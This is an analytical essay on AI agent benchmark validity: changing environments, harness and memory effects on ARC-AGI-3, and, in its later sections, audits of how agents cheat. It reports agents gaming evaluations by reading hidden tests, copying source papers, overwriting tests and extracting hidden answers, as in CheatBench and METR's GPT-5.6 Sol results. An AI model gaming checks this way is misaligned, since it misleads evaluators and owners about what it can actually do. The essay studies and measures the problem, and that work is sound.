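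The researchers calculate an interval for the overall score by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results and recalculating the average. When they resampled only the attempts, the intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. This rose to 95% only when they also resampled the configurations and scenarios, since an agent might have been given easy ones. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were too close to rank in April 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was clearly behind them.

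### Adding and removing tools

Companies also change what their software can do. An online shop might add payment by instalments and later remove an old search function. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, a system that uses code to make changes like these to a test environment.

ProEvolve represents the shop as a graph. Its points are fields in the shop's schemas, which define what each kind of record contains. Many of its arrows are tools. A tool that takes a customer's ID and returns their orders is an arrow from the ID to the orders. A language model proposes a change to the graph, and the system then updates the schemas, data and tools together so that, for example, a new payment tool doesn't refer to records that don't exist. Automated tests check the resulting code.

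Each series makes three changes in the same order. The first adds a capability, such as buying now and paying later. The second adds shortcuts, such as a single tool for retrieving a purchase history, which previously took several steps. The third removes tools but leaves another route where a task needs one. Li, Xie and colleagues generated 50 series from a shop with 51 tools, which gave 200 versions of the shop and 3,000 tasks. They also built a smaller set for airline bookings. About 96% of the shop versions and 87% of the airline versions had no detected faults in their tools.

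A simulated customer leads the agent through each task in stages and starts the next stage once the agent has found the necessary facts. The score is the average share of stages completed, so an agent can use any method that works.

| Model | Original shop | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
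| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

After the removals, four of the five models scored lower than in the original shop. GPT-5 made an average of 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Li, Xie and colleagues report that the shortcuts increased tool calls for every model, but their own figures show no change for DeepSeek and a fall from 9.5 to 8.1 for Qwen.

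Li, Xie and colleagues call these comparisons counterfactual, meaning they show how an agent would have done if one thing had been different. The design does not fully support that claim. ProEvolve draws new tasks from every version, so a score can fall because the tasks are harder. The last version also contains all three changes, so comparing it with the original shop does not isolate the effect of the removals.

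A better comparison is between the last version and the one just before it. All five models did worse on the last version, by 3 to 32 percentage points, which is better evidence that removals hurt performance. The researchers could rule out the effect of different tasks by giving the agents a common set of tasks that both versions allow.

In another experiment, agents received a record of work done in an earlier version of the shop, either in full or as a summary. Most made fewer tool calls but completed no more stages, and some completed fewer. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the full record and worse with the summary, while DeepSeek improved with both but made more calls. Li, Xie and colleagues suggest that the records were out of date. An agent's own notes could also become outdated, although in this experiment the designers had changed the shop.

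### Events that do not wait for the agent

In these tests, the environment stays the same while an agent decides what to do, even if the decision takes an hour. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated phone whose clock keeps running while the model composes its next action. Earlier tests of long-running agents often had no such clock. *ARE* (2025), the paper on Gaia2's underlying software, explains that Vending-Bench, for example, advances time only when the agent acts and delivers events such as customer purchases in a batch each simulated morning.

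Human annotators wrote 800 scenarios for the phone, which has 12 apps. In one, the agent arranges to view a property with the user's friend and has to update the calendar if she replies with a different time. In another, it messages the user's colleagues to ask who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Another 320 scenarios are versions of some of the original 800 that add tool errors and irrelevant messages, or make the agent work through other agents.

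The grader compares every action that changes the phone's state with a list of necessary actions, and checks their order and timing where they matter. The grader doesn't penalize reading, so the agent can look through any number of messages. Its results matched human labels on 98% of 450 test runs.

GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1%. It succeeded on 79.6% of the search tasks and 40.4% of the tasks that required adapting to new events, but on none of the time-sensitive ones. When Froger and colleagues repeated the time-sensitive tasks without counting the model's response time, GPT-5 rose from 0% to 34.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet, which responds faster, rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Because the agents and tasks were the same in both conditions, this is one of the better-controlled demonstrations that changes outside the agent affect its score.

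The ranking of GPT-5's minimal and high reasoning settings reverses when tasks are time-sensitive. On those tasks, GPT-5 solved 5.2% with minimal reasoning and 0% with high reasoning. On ordinary sequences of actions, it solved 31.9% with minimal reasoning and 69.2% with high reasoning. A benchmark that pauses while the agent reasons would favour the slower, high-reasoning setting even for urgent tasks, such as getting a cab within three minutes.

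GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the time-sensitive tasks when its thinking took no time, so speed was not the only difficulty. The harness may account for some of these failures, because it allowed only one action at a time and some tasks required several within a short time.

These results are for models from 2025 or earlier. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores, lists a September 2025 submission date for GPT-5's score of 42.1%. Newer models may be faster as well as more capable, so that score is a poor guide to current agents.

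Not every disturbance makes a large difference. Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports how well agents keep their accuracy on an airline customer-service test when researchers introduce tool faults, change the structure of the environment or reword the instructions. The eight most robust agents scored between 0.93 and 1.00 for faults and structural changes. Rewording affected some of them more, with scores as low as 0.84. Because these agents top the ranking, their scores show only that some agents cope almost perfectly with these particular changes.

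### A customer who also changes settings

In technical support, the person who needs help also has to do some of the work. Barres and colleagues built a simulated telephone company helpdesk in which the agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer, played by a second language model, can change the phone's settings. The customer has 30 tools, including one that turns airplane mode on or off. The agent and the customer therefore each work in an environment that the other is changing. For example, if the agent enables roaming on the account, the customer's phone can then connect abroad.

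A program generates the tasks by combining phone faults, such as airplane mode being on and mobile data being off. It checks that the phone works only after all the repairs. Barres and colleagues selected 114 of the 2,285 combinations and graded agents on the final state of the account and phone.

They also ran a version without a customer, in which the agent operated the phone itself. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower with the customer than without, and the rate for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, was 25 points lower. Sharing control may not explain the whole drop, because the agents working alone also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as a solution, while those with a customer had to find out what was wrong. In a third version, the agents worked with a customer but received the full list of correct steps. Both did better, so planning the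 repair was also part of the difficulty.

Agents also generally did worse when the simulated customer was a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming than when the customer was an office administrator who was comfortable with phones.

When the benchmark appeared in June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telephone tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a list of published scores, now has Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. The best models can help a simulated customer with nearly all of these faults, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

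Such scores depend on how the evaluator runs the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, reported in April that GPT-5.5 gained seven points on the telephone tasks. If that gain was over GPT-5.4, the older model can't have scored more than 93% in the company's own runs.

The simulated customer can also cause failures. Barres and colleagues reviewed 50 conversations and found three in which the customer's mistakes made the task impossible. At that rate, a perfect agent would average about 94%. The later scores above 99% suggest that such mistakes became rarer, perhaps because evaluators improved the simulated customer or because better agents gave it clearer instructions.

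### The agent's own earlier changes

| Test | What changes | Source of the change | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiWorld | Request, data, appearance, starting screen | Designers | Between attempts |
| ProEvolve | Tools and schemas | Program run by the designers | Between versions |
| Gaia2 | Messages, appointments, tool errors | Scheduled events | During an attempt |
| τ²-bench | Settings on the customer's phone | Simulated customer | During an attempt |

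These experiments provide fairly good evidence that agents' scores depend on their starting state and on outside change, although the size of the effect varies with the agent and the change. They provide much less evidence about how agents adapt to changes they made themselves. An agent in τ²-bench may have to deal with a setting it got wrong earlier in the same conversation. This affects its score, but nobody measured the effect separately, and the mistake does not carry over to the next task.

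Like the Animal-AI arena, DigiWorld varies the starting states, but the agent's actions do not affect them. It therefore estimates the reset average R(A) over a wider range of states, not the lasting average L_n(A).

DigiWorld's checks exclude some of the states that an agent is likely to create, so an agent that copes with three contacts or fifty has not been shown to cope with the effects of its own earlier work. If an agent wastes a customer's money on its first task, it may be unable to make a payment on its second. DigiWorld would remove the second task as infeasible, although in regular use the failed payment would be the agent's fault. Similarly, if an agent fills in next month's forms while doing this month's, its next task becomes trivial, and the checks would remove that task too.

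The usual arguments for a sandbox and a reset also apply to DigiWorld, where D'Oro and colleagues could not have changed only the theme without both. But the designers don't have to invent the state that the reset restores. They could let an agent complete twenty tasks in the banking app, save the resulting database, and start as many later attempts from it as they need. They could then compare copies of the agent that start from this database with copies that start from a clean one. Each agent would need a database from its own earlier work, and the designers would have to count any task that the agent had made impossible as a failure instead of filtering it out.

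## Experiments that let agents keep the tools and notes they make

An evaluator can measure what an agent gains or loses from its earlier changes by giving two copies of the agent the same tasks in the same order. One copy keeps its files, notes and tools from task to task, and the other starts each task with an empty workspace. Both receive a fresh version of the software they have to repair, so their workspaces differ only in what the first copy saved.

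Let k_i be the success rate on the i-th task for copies that keep their work, and e_i the rate for copies that lose it. The average of k_i − e_i over the sequence estimates the agent's carry-over. The difference on the first task, k_1 − e_1, should be close to zero because no copy has saved anything yet. If it isn't, either chance or the instructions made the two groups behave differently.

What an agent is told about whether its files will be kept can affect its results, because it may build a tool only if it expects to keep it. Agent B, from the earlier worked example, succeeds on half its tasks without a tool, but it can spend one task building a tool that raises its later success rate to 80%. Over ten tasks, it expects 7.2 successes if it keeps the tool. If it knows it will lose everything, it never builds one and expects 5. If the evaluator promises to keep the files but erases them,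 B builds a new tool every time and completes no tasks. The gain from keeping files is therefore 2.2 successes compared with a control in which B is told the truth, and 7.2 compared with one in which B is deceived. An owner deciding whether to give B a lasting workspace needs the smaller figure, because the larger one includes work that B wasted because of the false promise.

### Task order and repeated answers

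If an agent keeps its tools through a series of ten tasks, a tool it writes during the first can help with the other nine, and a tool it writes later can help with fewer, so the measured gain depends on the order of the tasks. Ten well-chosen orders are enough for every task to appear once in each position and once directly after each of the others. The evaluator can run all ten orders in both arms and average the results. If the agent's real work always arrives in one order, as in a company's month-end routine, it is better to test in that order.

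These experiments measure how work on earlier tasks affects performance on later ones, but some of this carry-over can be misleading. For example, if the seventh task contains the same fault as the second, the agent can paste in the repair it saved earlier. To detect this, the evaluator can freeze the notes at the end of the sequence and give them to fresh copies of the agent on three sets of tasks: the old ones, new ones of the same kind, and unrelated ones. If the notes help only with the old tasks, they probably contain answers. If they also help with new tasks of the same kind, the agent has saved something more general. Worse performance on the unrelated tasks would suggest that the notes distract or mislead the agent.

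Both arms of the experiment should include any tools that people supply. If the evaluator gives a search program only to the copy of the agent that keeps its files, the agent will get credit for the evaluator's work.

### Memory within a single game

Comparisons on *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, are close to this design, but they vary what an agent remembers within a task instead of between tasks. Each task is a small turn-based game without instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover what its moves do and how to win. People can solve all the games.

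The score rewards efficiency, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. If a level takes a human h actions and the agent a actions, the agent earns (h/a)², up to 1. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels carry more weight, so a score of 60% does not mean that the agent won 60% of the games.

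OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

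OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than the official score suggests, and it reported only the combined effect of the two settings. But the comparison uses the same model and the same games, so it is good evidence that erasing an agent's earlier thinking can lower its score considerably.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model selects which visible notes to carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management that the model's developer designed. For Astra, this means preserving a hidden record of its reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations.

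ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
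| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 36 percentage points, and at low effort it is about 80. ARC Prize uses single runs, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little. The gap between the harnesses is large at all six settings, which makes it much harder to attribute to chance. The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper, costing roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

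More reasoning helped greatly in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other. Oddly, Astra did better in the other harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. Without private reasoning, it may have put more of its thinking into visible notes, which that harness keeps. This would fit OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, but one run at each setting isn't enough to confirm it.

ARC Prize uses the Standard score for like-for-like comparisons between models from different companies, since they all use the same interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra's 62.7% therefore measures how it compares with other models when each has to manage its own notes, while the 99.9% measures Astra together with OpenAI's context management, a setup closer to what a customer would use.

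People have already mistaken gains from a harness for gains from a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in the outlet's own coverage. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra's best was 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but more than a third of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

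A shared interface may not suit every model equally well. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards that reasoning removes something they normally rely on. After OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize defended its standard setup as a fair basis for comparison. According to The Decoder, the remaining dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of interface that lacked some features.

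Both harnesses concern memory within a single game. They show how much an agent can lose when it forgets its own work halfway through a task, but not whether notes from its first nine games would help it in the tenth.

### Who made the tools

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox where the model could write and run code. In one maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added programs for handling combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra made these tools itself, but people supplied the sandbox. ARC Prize attributes results in this setup to the model and its tools combined, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

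Other tests used harnesses that people had built. The Decoder reports that, in testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained a strategy for the first environment that was useless in the second. If evaluators had tested only the first, they might have credited the model with an understanding of the game that came from the engineers who built the harness.

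Giving an agent somewhere to keep notes is not enough for a high score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May test in which OpenClaw, an agent harness with memory and code execution, scored 5.2% on the public games. ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as it could into another harness, which scored 95.3%. These entries are not a controlled comparison, but a gap this large is a reason to ask who supplied the knowledge in any harness that scores well.

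Many harnesses fall between these cases. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against past moves and uses it to plan. The researchers devised this method, but the model writes the programs. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.33% in the official one. ARC Prize has not verified the result. The researchers also used more reasoning to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score, which favours their harness but is unlikely to explain the 82-point difference.

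### Notes from another agent

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an experiment by Agno, which makes software for building agents, that comes closer to letting an agent keep notes between attempts. An agent running on GPT-5.6 wrote manuals about what it had learned and eventually won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. Agno then gave the manuals to an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model from Google.

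With the manuals, the Gemini agent's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 out of 100, and its output fell from 195,000 to 65,000 tokens per game. These are Agno's own figures, which it presents as evidence that a company can let its best model work on hard cases and then give the notes to a cheaper one.

The manuals appear to cover the same public games used for scoring, so the gain may come mostly from stored answers. ARC Prize describes the games' rules as deterministic, so a list of winning moves could work again, as the replay scripts did on OSWorld and MobileWorld. Agno's result shows that one model can use another's notes. To show that the notes contain general lessons about exploring unfamiliar games, Agno would have to test them on games that GPT-5.6 had never played.

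### Artifacts that outlast their makers

*TerraLingua* (2026), from researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, runs a whole population of language-model agents without resetting their environment. The agents live on a two-dimensional grid, where they gather food, exchange energy, send messages and reproduce. They have limited lifespans, but they can write text artifacts that stay on the grid after they die. Later agents can read these artifacts, revise them or build new ones from them.

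The researchers compare this with niche construction. They argue that a population like this can become more complex only through changes in its shared environment, because a language model's weights are usually frozen.

A separate language-model system, the AI Anthropologist, analyses the records without affecting what happens on the grid. The researchers report cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government and branching families of artifacts. They trace differences between runs to particular innovations and forms of organisation. They conclude that lasting artifacts support behavioural and cultural complexity.

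This is reasonable evidence that agents can build on text left by others, but it provides little evidence about whether doing so helps them work better. The agents have no set objectives, so there is no success rate to measure with and without the artifacts. A population could write elaborate rules that don't help any agent find food. The AI Anthropologist's judgements also depend on how a language model interprets what other language models wrote.

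TerraLingua is still a useful comparison for some real workplaces, because agents that share a code repository also have limited histories and leave documents for successors who can't question the author. But an employer usually gives those agents tasks and deletes files that cause trouble, while the agents in TerraLingua decide for themselves what to do.

### Paying for a change that never happens

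A population that can alter its environment may differ from one that can't because the alteration is useful, or because the effort of making it changes behaviour. Anushka Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, separated these explanations with a sham control, the equivalent of a placebo.

Sharma's agents are far simpler than language models. A population of 512 lives on a grid of 128 × 128 cells, and at each step an agent's genome determines whether it moves, secretes a chemical or does nothing. Genomes mutate over the generations, and the designer limits which ones are viable instead of scoring agents for good behaviour. In an earlier version, the agents' behaviour had stopped becoming more varied, and Sharma tested whether secretion would make its variety grow again.

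In the real condition, secretion uses 0.05 units of an agent's energy and adds the chemical to its surroundings. In the sham condition, the agent runs the same code and loses the same amount of energy, but the program does not add the chemical. Sharma ran each condition ten times for 50,000 generations.

The chemical reached an average concentration of 0.478 in the real condition and zero in the sham, so the agents had changed their environment, but this had no visible effect on their behaviour. The complexity of their action sequences was 0.068 in both conditions, the variety of their behaviour did not grow in either, and no other measure differed.

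Sharma concludes that this kind of niche construction can't overcome the limit in agents with such a simple genome. That conclusion depends on whether the agents could detect the chemical they secrete. Her general description of their senses includes two other chemicals and the agent's own energy, but not this one. If that description also holds for this experiment, the agents couldn't sense the chemical, and the null result is weak evidence about the effects of lasting changes. She also reports only averages, so it's hard to judge how small an effect the experiment could have detected.

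In a later version, Sharma replaced the genome with a small network that could grow, and protected new kinds of agent from early elimination. After 5,000 generations in four runs, the real and sham populations differed in genome complexity and number of species. She calls this result preliminary. It fits the idea that lasting changes matter only to agents that can use them, but there were only four runs, and the new version changed both the genome and the rules for competition.

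The sham control would also work for coding agents, although the numbers from such a world do not transfer to them because they can read a note and understand what it is for. A harness could accept an agent's note, count the time and tokens as usual, and then discard the note before the next task. This would separate the benefit of having the note later from the benefit of writing it. Writing out a plan may help an agent with its current task even if it never sees the plan again. If the harness also clears the agent's history, the agent cannot tell that the note is gone. For an agent like B, the evaluator would also need the honest control, because B would waste every task rebuilding its tool.

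Another useful control would be to replace the agent's saved notes with equally long notes from unrelated tasks. If the agent improved just as much, the content of its own notes could not explain the improvement.

### Are useful notes a capability?

A sceptic could accept that agents do better with their notes but deny that this reflects capability. The harness determines what an agent can save and when it sees it again, and the notes may simply contain answers. A principle in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) backs this objection: a score supports a claim about a capability only if success on the test requires that capability. The paper notes that behaviour that is ordinary elsewhere can break this condition. For example, programmers often save results to avoid repeating a calculation, but reusing results from a warm-up run can invalidate a speed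 test.

Deciding what to write down is arguably a skill in itself, because an agent has to recognise which facts will matter later, record them accurately and leave out the rest. Astra provided some evidence for this in the Standard harness, where it invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules of a game and its unfinished plans. ARC Prize found its notes more precise and denser than those of other models. GPT-5.6 Sol could also keep notes in the Standard harness but scored 7.8%, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's 62.7%. Better notes may have contributed, but Astra may also have been better at working out the rules.

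The Standard harness may test note-making more directly than the Provider Adapter does, because the model has little besides its notes to rely on and poor ones hurt its performance. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning automatically, so a model that writes poor notes can still do well.

An evaluator could separate skill at writing notes from skill at using them by exchanging notes between agents. Two models would each write notes on one set of tasks, and fresh copies of both would then attempt new tasks with each model's notes. If both readers did better with the first model's notes, that model would be the better writer. If one reader did better than the other with both models' notes, it might be better at using notes or just better at the tasks. A run without notes would help distinguish these explanations. Agno's experiment covers only part of this design. It shows that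 Gemini 3.7 Flash can use GPT-5.6's manuals, but not how well it would do with its own.

The objection about stored answers is strongest when the claim is about unfamiliar problems. It is weaker for an owner whose problems often recur, since looking up last month's repair may be the best way to do the job. Suppose a company's work resembled Agno's games and the manuals helped only with repeats. The Gemini agent would then average about 55 if 30% of the company's tasks were repeats, and just over 90 if 90% were.

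## Audits of how agent runs were scored

Auditors check how a run was scored by reading its trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent did. The trace often shows whether the agent solved the task or found the answer somewhere, which the final score can't show. Auditors compare the trace with what the agent submitted and with what the grader gave credit for. They have found that some graders credit work the agent did not do and others reject correct work.

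### Protocol validity

Shao and colleagues use the term protocol validity for their principle that success on a test must require the ability it is meant to measure. A protocol is the whole process that leads from a task to a score, and it has four parts. The environment, E, contains what the agent can inspect and change. The information flow, I, determines what the agent can learn as it works. The scoring function, S, assigns credit. Verification, V, provides evidence that the agent earned the credit in the intended way. In the date function example, the tests belong to S, and a check that the agent did not edit them or copy the developers' repair belongs to V.

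Shao and colleagues describe a failure of validity as a chain: Expose → Exploit → Mislead. The protocol exposes a shortcut, for example by leaving the hidden tests where the agent can read them. The agent exploits the shortcut to raise its score, and the score then misleads anyone who takes it as evidence of the intended ability. An exposed file does no harm if the agent never opens it or would have submitted the same work without it. A score can also mislead without any exploit. In one task, an agent read a book chapter but never wrote the required summary, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks.

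The size of the error is the gap

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. The empty summary scored 1 and deserved 0, so G was 1. Measuring S_intended usually means closing the shortcut and running the task again, or correcting the grader and rescoring the old submission.

G describes a single case, so the effect on a benchmark's average also depends on how often agents take the shortcut. If a shortcut adds 0.8 to the score in 10% of runs, the average rises by 0.08, or eight percentage points.

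### A published sorting network

In one task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, an agent had to search for a small sorting network. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that must sort its inputs whatever order they start in. Each comparison looks at two positions and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. For 16 inputs, a network based on bubble sort needs 120 comparisons. The task description mentioned a known network with 60, and anyone can look up how to build it. The agent submitted that network, with no sign of a search in its trace, and received the full score of 1.0.

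The grader judged the network correctly. A computer can verify such a network completely by testing it on all 65,536 sequences of 16 zeros and ones, because a network that sorts all of these will sort any 16 numbers. The mistake was to treat the score as evidence of skill at searching. Resetting the environment wouldn't have helped, because an agent that remembers the network from its training can write it down again after each reset.

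Shao and colleagues would replace the task with a new or unpublished one and withhold the best known answer. That is the right fix if the designer wants to test how well an agent searches for a solution, but a company that only needed a sorting network would do better with an agent that knew the published one.

### The HackDetect audit

Shao and colleagues built HackDetect to look for such cases on a larger scale. It examines finished runs, first picking out events that might matter, such as an agent opening a private file. A language model then judges whether the protocol exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader credited the result. Finally, a program checks that every event and file the model cites exists in the record.

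In an audit of 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks, HackDetect reported problems in 331 of 494 traces (67.0%) from Frontier Science, OpenAI's test of scientific research tasks, and in 24 of 36 AutoLab tasks (66.7%). The rate was 21.7% or lower in every other group, and zero in five of them. On Frontier Science, the agents had mostly found the paper each question was based on and copied its solution.

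Although the two highest rates are nearly equal, they measure different things. The Frontier Science agents made 960 attempts, and the audit covered only the 494 that passed. Two thirds is the share of those passes that are suspect, which is the figure someone needs when deciding what a pass means. Only about a third of all attempts both passed and raised a problem. The AutoLab figure counts tasks that contained a shortcut, whether or not the agent took it. In one of them, the agent could have read the expected results but wrote a genuine program for joining two tables. In another, it could have reused results between timed trials but wrote a real sorting routine. In their summary, Shao and colleagues describe both rates as evidence of exposures and reward hacking, which makes the AutoLab agents look worse than the detailed audit does.

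Five other groups, including three versions of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, consisted of traces that already looked suspicious, so their rates can't be used to estimate how often agents take shortcuts on those benchmarks. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues that found a much lower rate on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Agents had looked up public solutions or overwritten tests in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

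The judge's errors probably make the Frontier Science rate too low. People labelled 53 of the traces by hand and found that the agent had copied from a source in 38. HackDetect caught 29 of those and wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine solutions. In the other three, the agent had answered from memory without using any tools. HackDetect does not count this as copying, so an agent that had memorised the paper during training would pass the audit.

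GPT-5.5 was the default judge and also produced 283 of the 494 Frontier Science traces. The audit flagged 65.0% of GPT-5.5's passes and 69.7% of those by Kimi K2.6, a model from another company. With samples of this size, the difference could be chance. The comparison shows no sign that the judge was very lenient towards its own traces, but it can't exclude some leniency. Adding a second judge from another developer would be a simple way to check.

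Shao and colleagues could calculate G in only five cases. Two came from the designers of EdgeBench, an agent benchmark, who had reported problems they found while building it.

| Case | Gap G | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Empty chapter summary | 1.00 | Rescoring after rejecting invalid submissions |
| EdgeBench, loophole in an anti-cheating check | 0.859 | Paired scores from the designers |
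| EdgeBench, hidden targets inferred from feedback | 0.835 | Paired scores from the designers |
| Causal-discovery task whose data order revealed the answer | 0.621 | Data in an order that revealed nothing |
| Frontier Science, copied papers | 0.447 | Runs that did not use the source |

The researchers built the causal-discovery case as a probe. These cases show that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but they were not a random sample of tasks, so the range of 0.45 to 1.00 is weak evidence of how much scores are typically inflated. The Frontier Science gap is the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average of the rest (0.403). If the agents' own searches determined which runs closely matched the paper, other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

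### Whose intent counts

Many of the agents in the audit broke no explicit rule, so it is debatable whether they cheated. In a late 2025 account of cheating in agent evaluations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt did not forbid it and the model had no reason to know better. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue that matters for how people can use the model.

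This definition is used because a score loses its meaning whether or not the model is to blame. If an agent passes by reading the answer, its score is a poor guide to how it will do on a problem with no written answer. NIST also points out that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

*CheatBench* (2026), a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives some idea of how large this unfairness could be. It plants opportunities to cheat in tasks ranging from coding to mathematical research. Cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Suppose two agents could each solve half of a benchmark's tasks honestly, and a fifth of the tasks contained a shortcut that always worked. An agent that took 78% of the shortcuts would score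 about 58%, and one that took 11% would score about 51%. Cheating rates on a real benchmark would differ, since they depend on the shortcuts available. According to *CheatBench*, a low score shows only that an agent passed up the planted opportunities.

Another way to measure cheating is to give agents tasks that have no honest solution. NIST describes "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, built by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, that agents can pass only by taking a shortcut. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These rates probably overstate how often agents cheat in normal tests, because an agent may be more likely to cheat on a task it can't solve honestly.

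Defining cheating by what evaluators intended causes problems when they haven't written their intentions down. The description of the sorting-network task mentioned the best known answer, and an agent could reasonably have taken that as permission to use it. An evaluator who decides what was intended only after seeing the results could also explain away an unwelcome score. Evaluators would avoid both problems if they stated the ability being tested and the permitted resources before the run.

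### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who agree that an agent cheated still have to decide what to do with the run. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced this decision in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks.

METR expresses an agent's ability as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The estimate comes from fitting a curve to the agent's results on tasks of many lengths, which can be written as

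p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. For example, Sol obtained information about hidden tests and extracted hidden code that revealed an expected answer. Sol's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with detected cheating.

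| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months over six years, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. At that rate, a 24-fold increase takes more than two and a half years. At the four-month doubling time given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it takes about a year and a half. Other weaknesses in the method have smaller effects. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's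 data, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Each scoring rule depends on an assumption about how Sol would have done if it had worked honestly. Counting the cheating runs as failures is correct if Sol would have failed all those tasks, and counting them as successes is correct if it would have solved them all. Discarding them is correct only if the tasks were no harder for Sol than others of the same length, which is doubtful because an agent may cheat because it is stuck.

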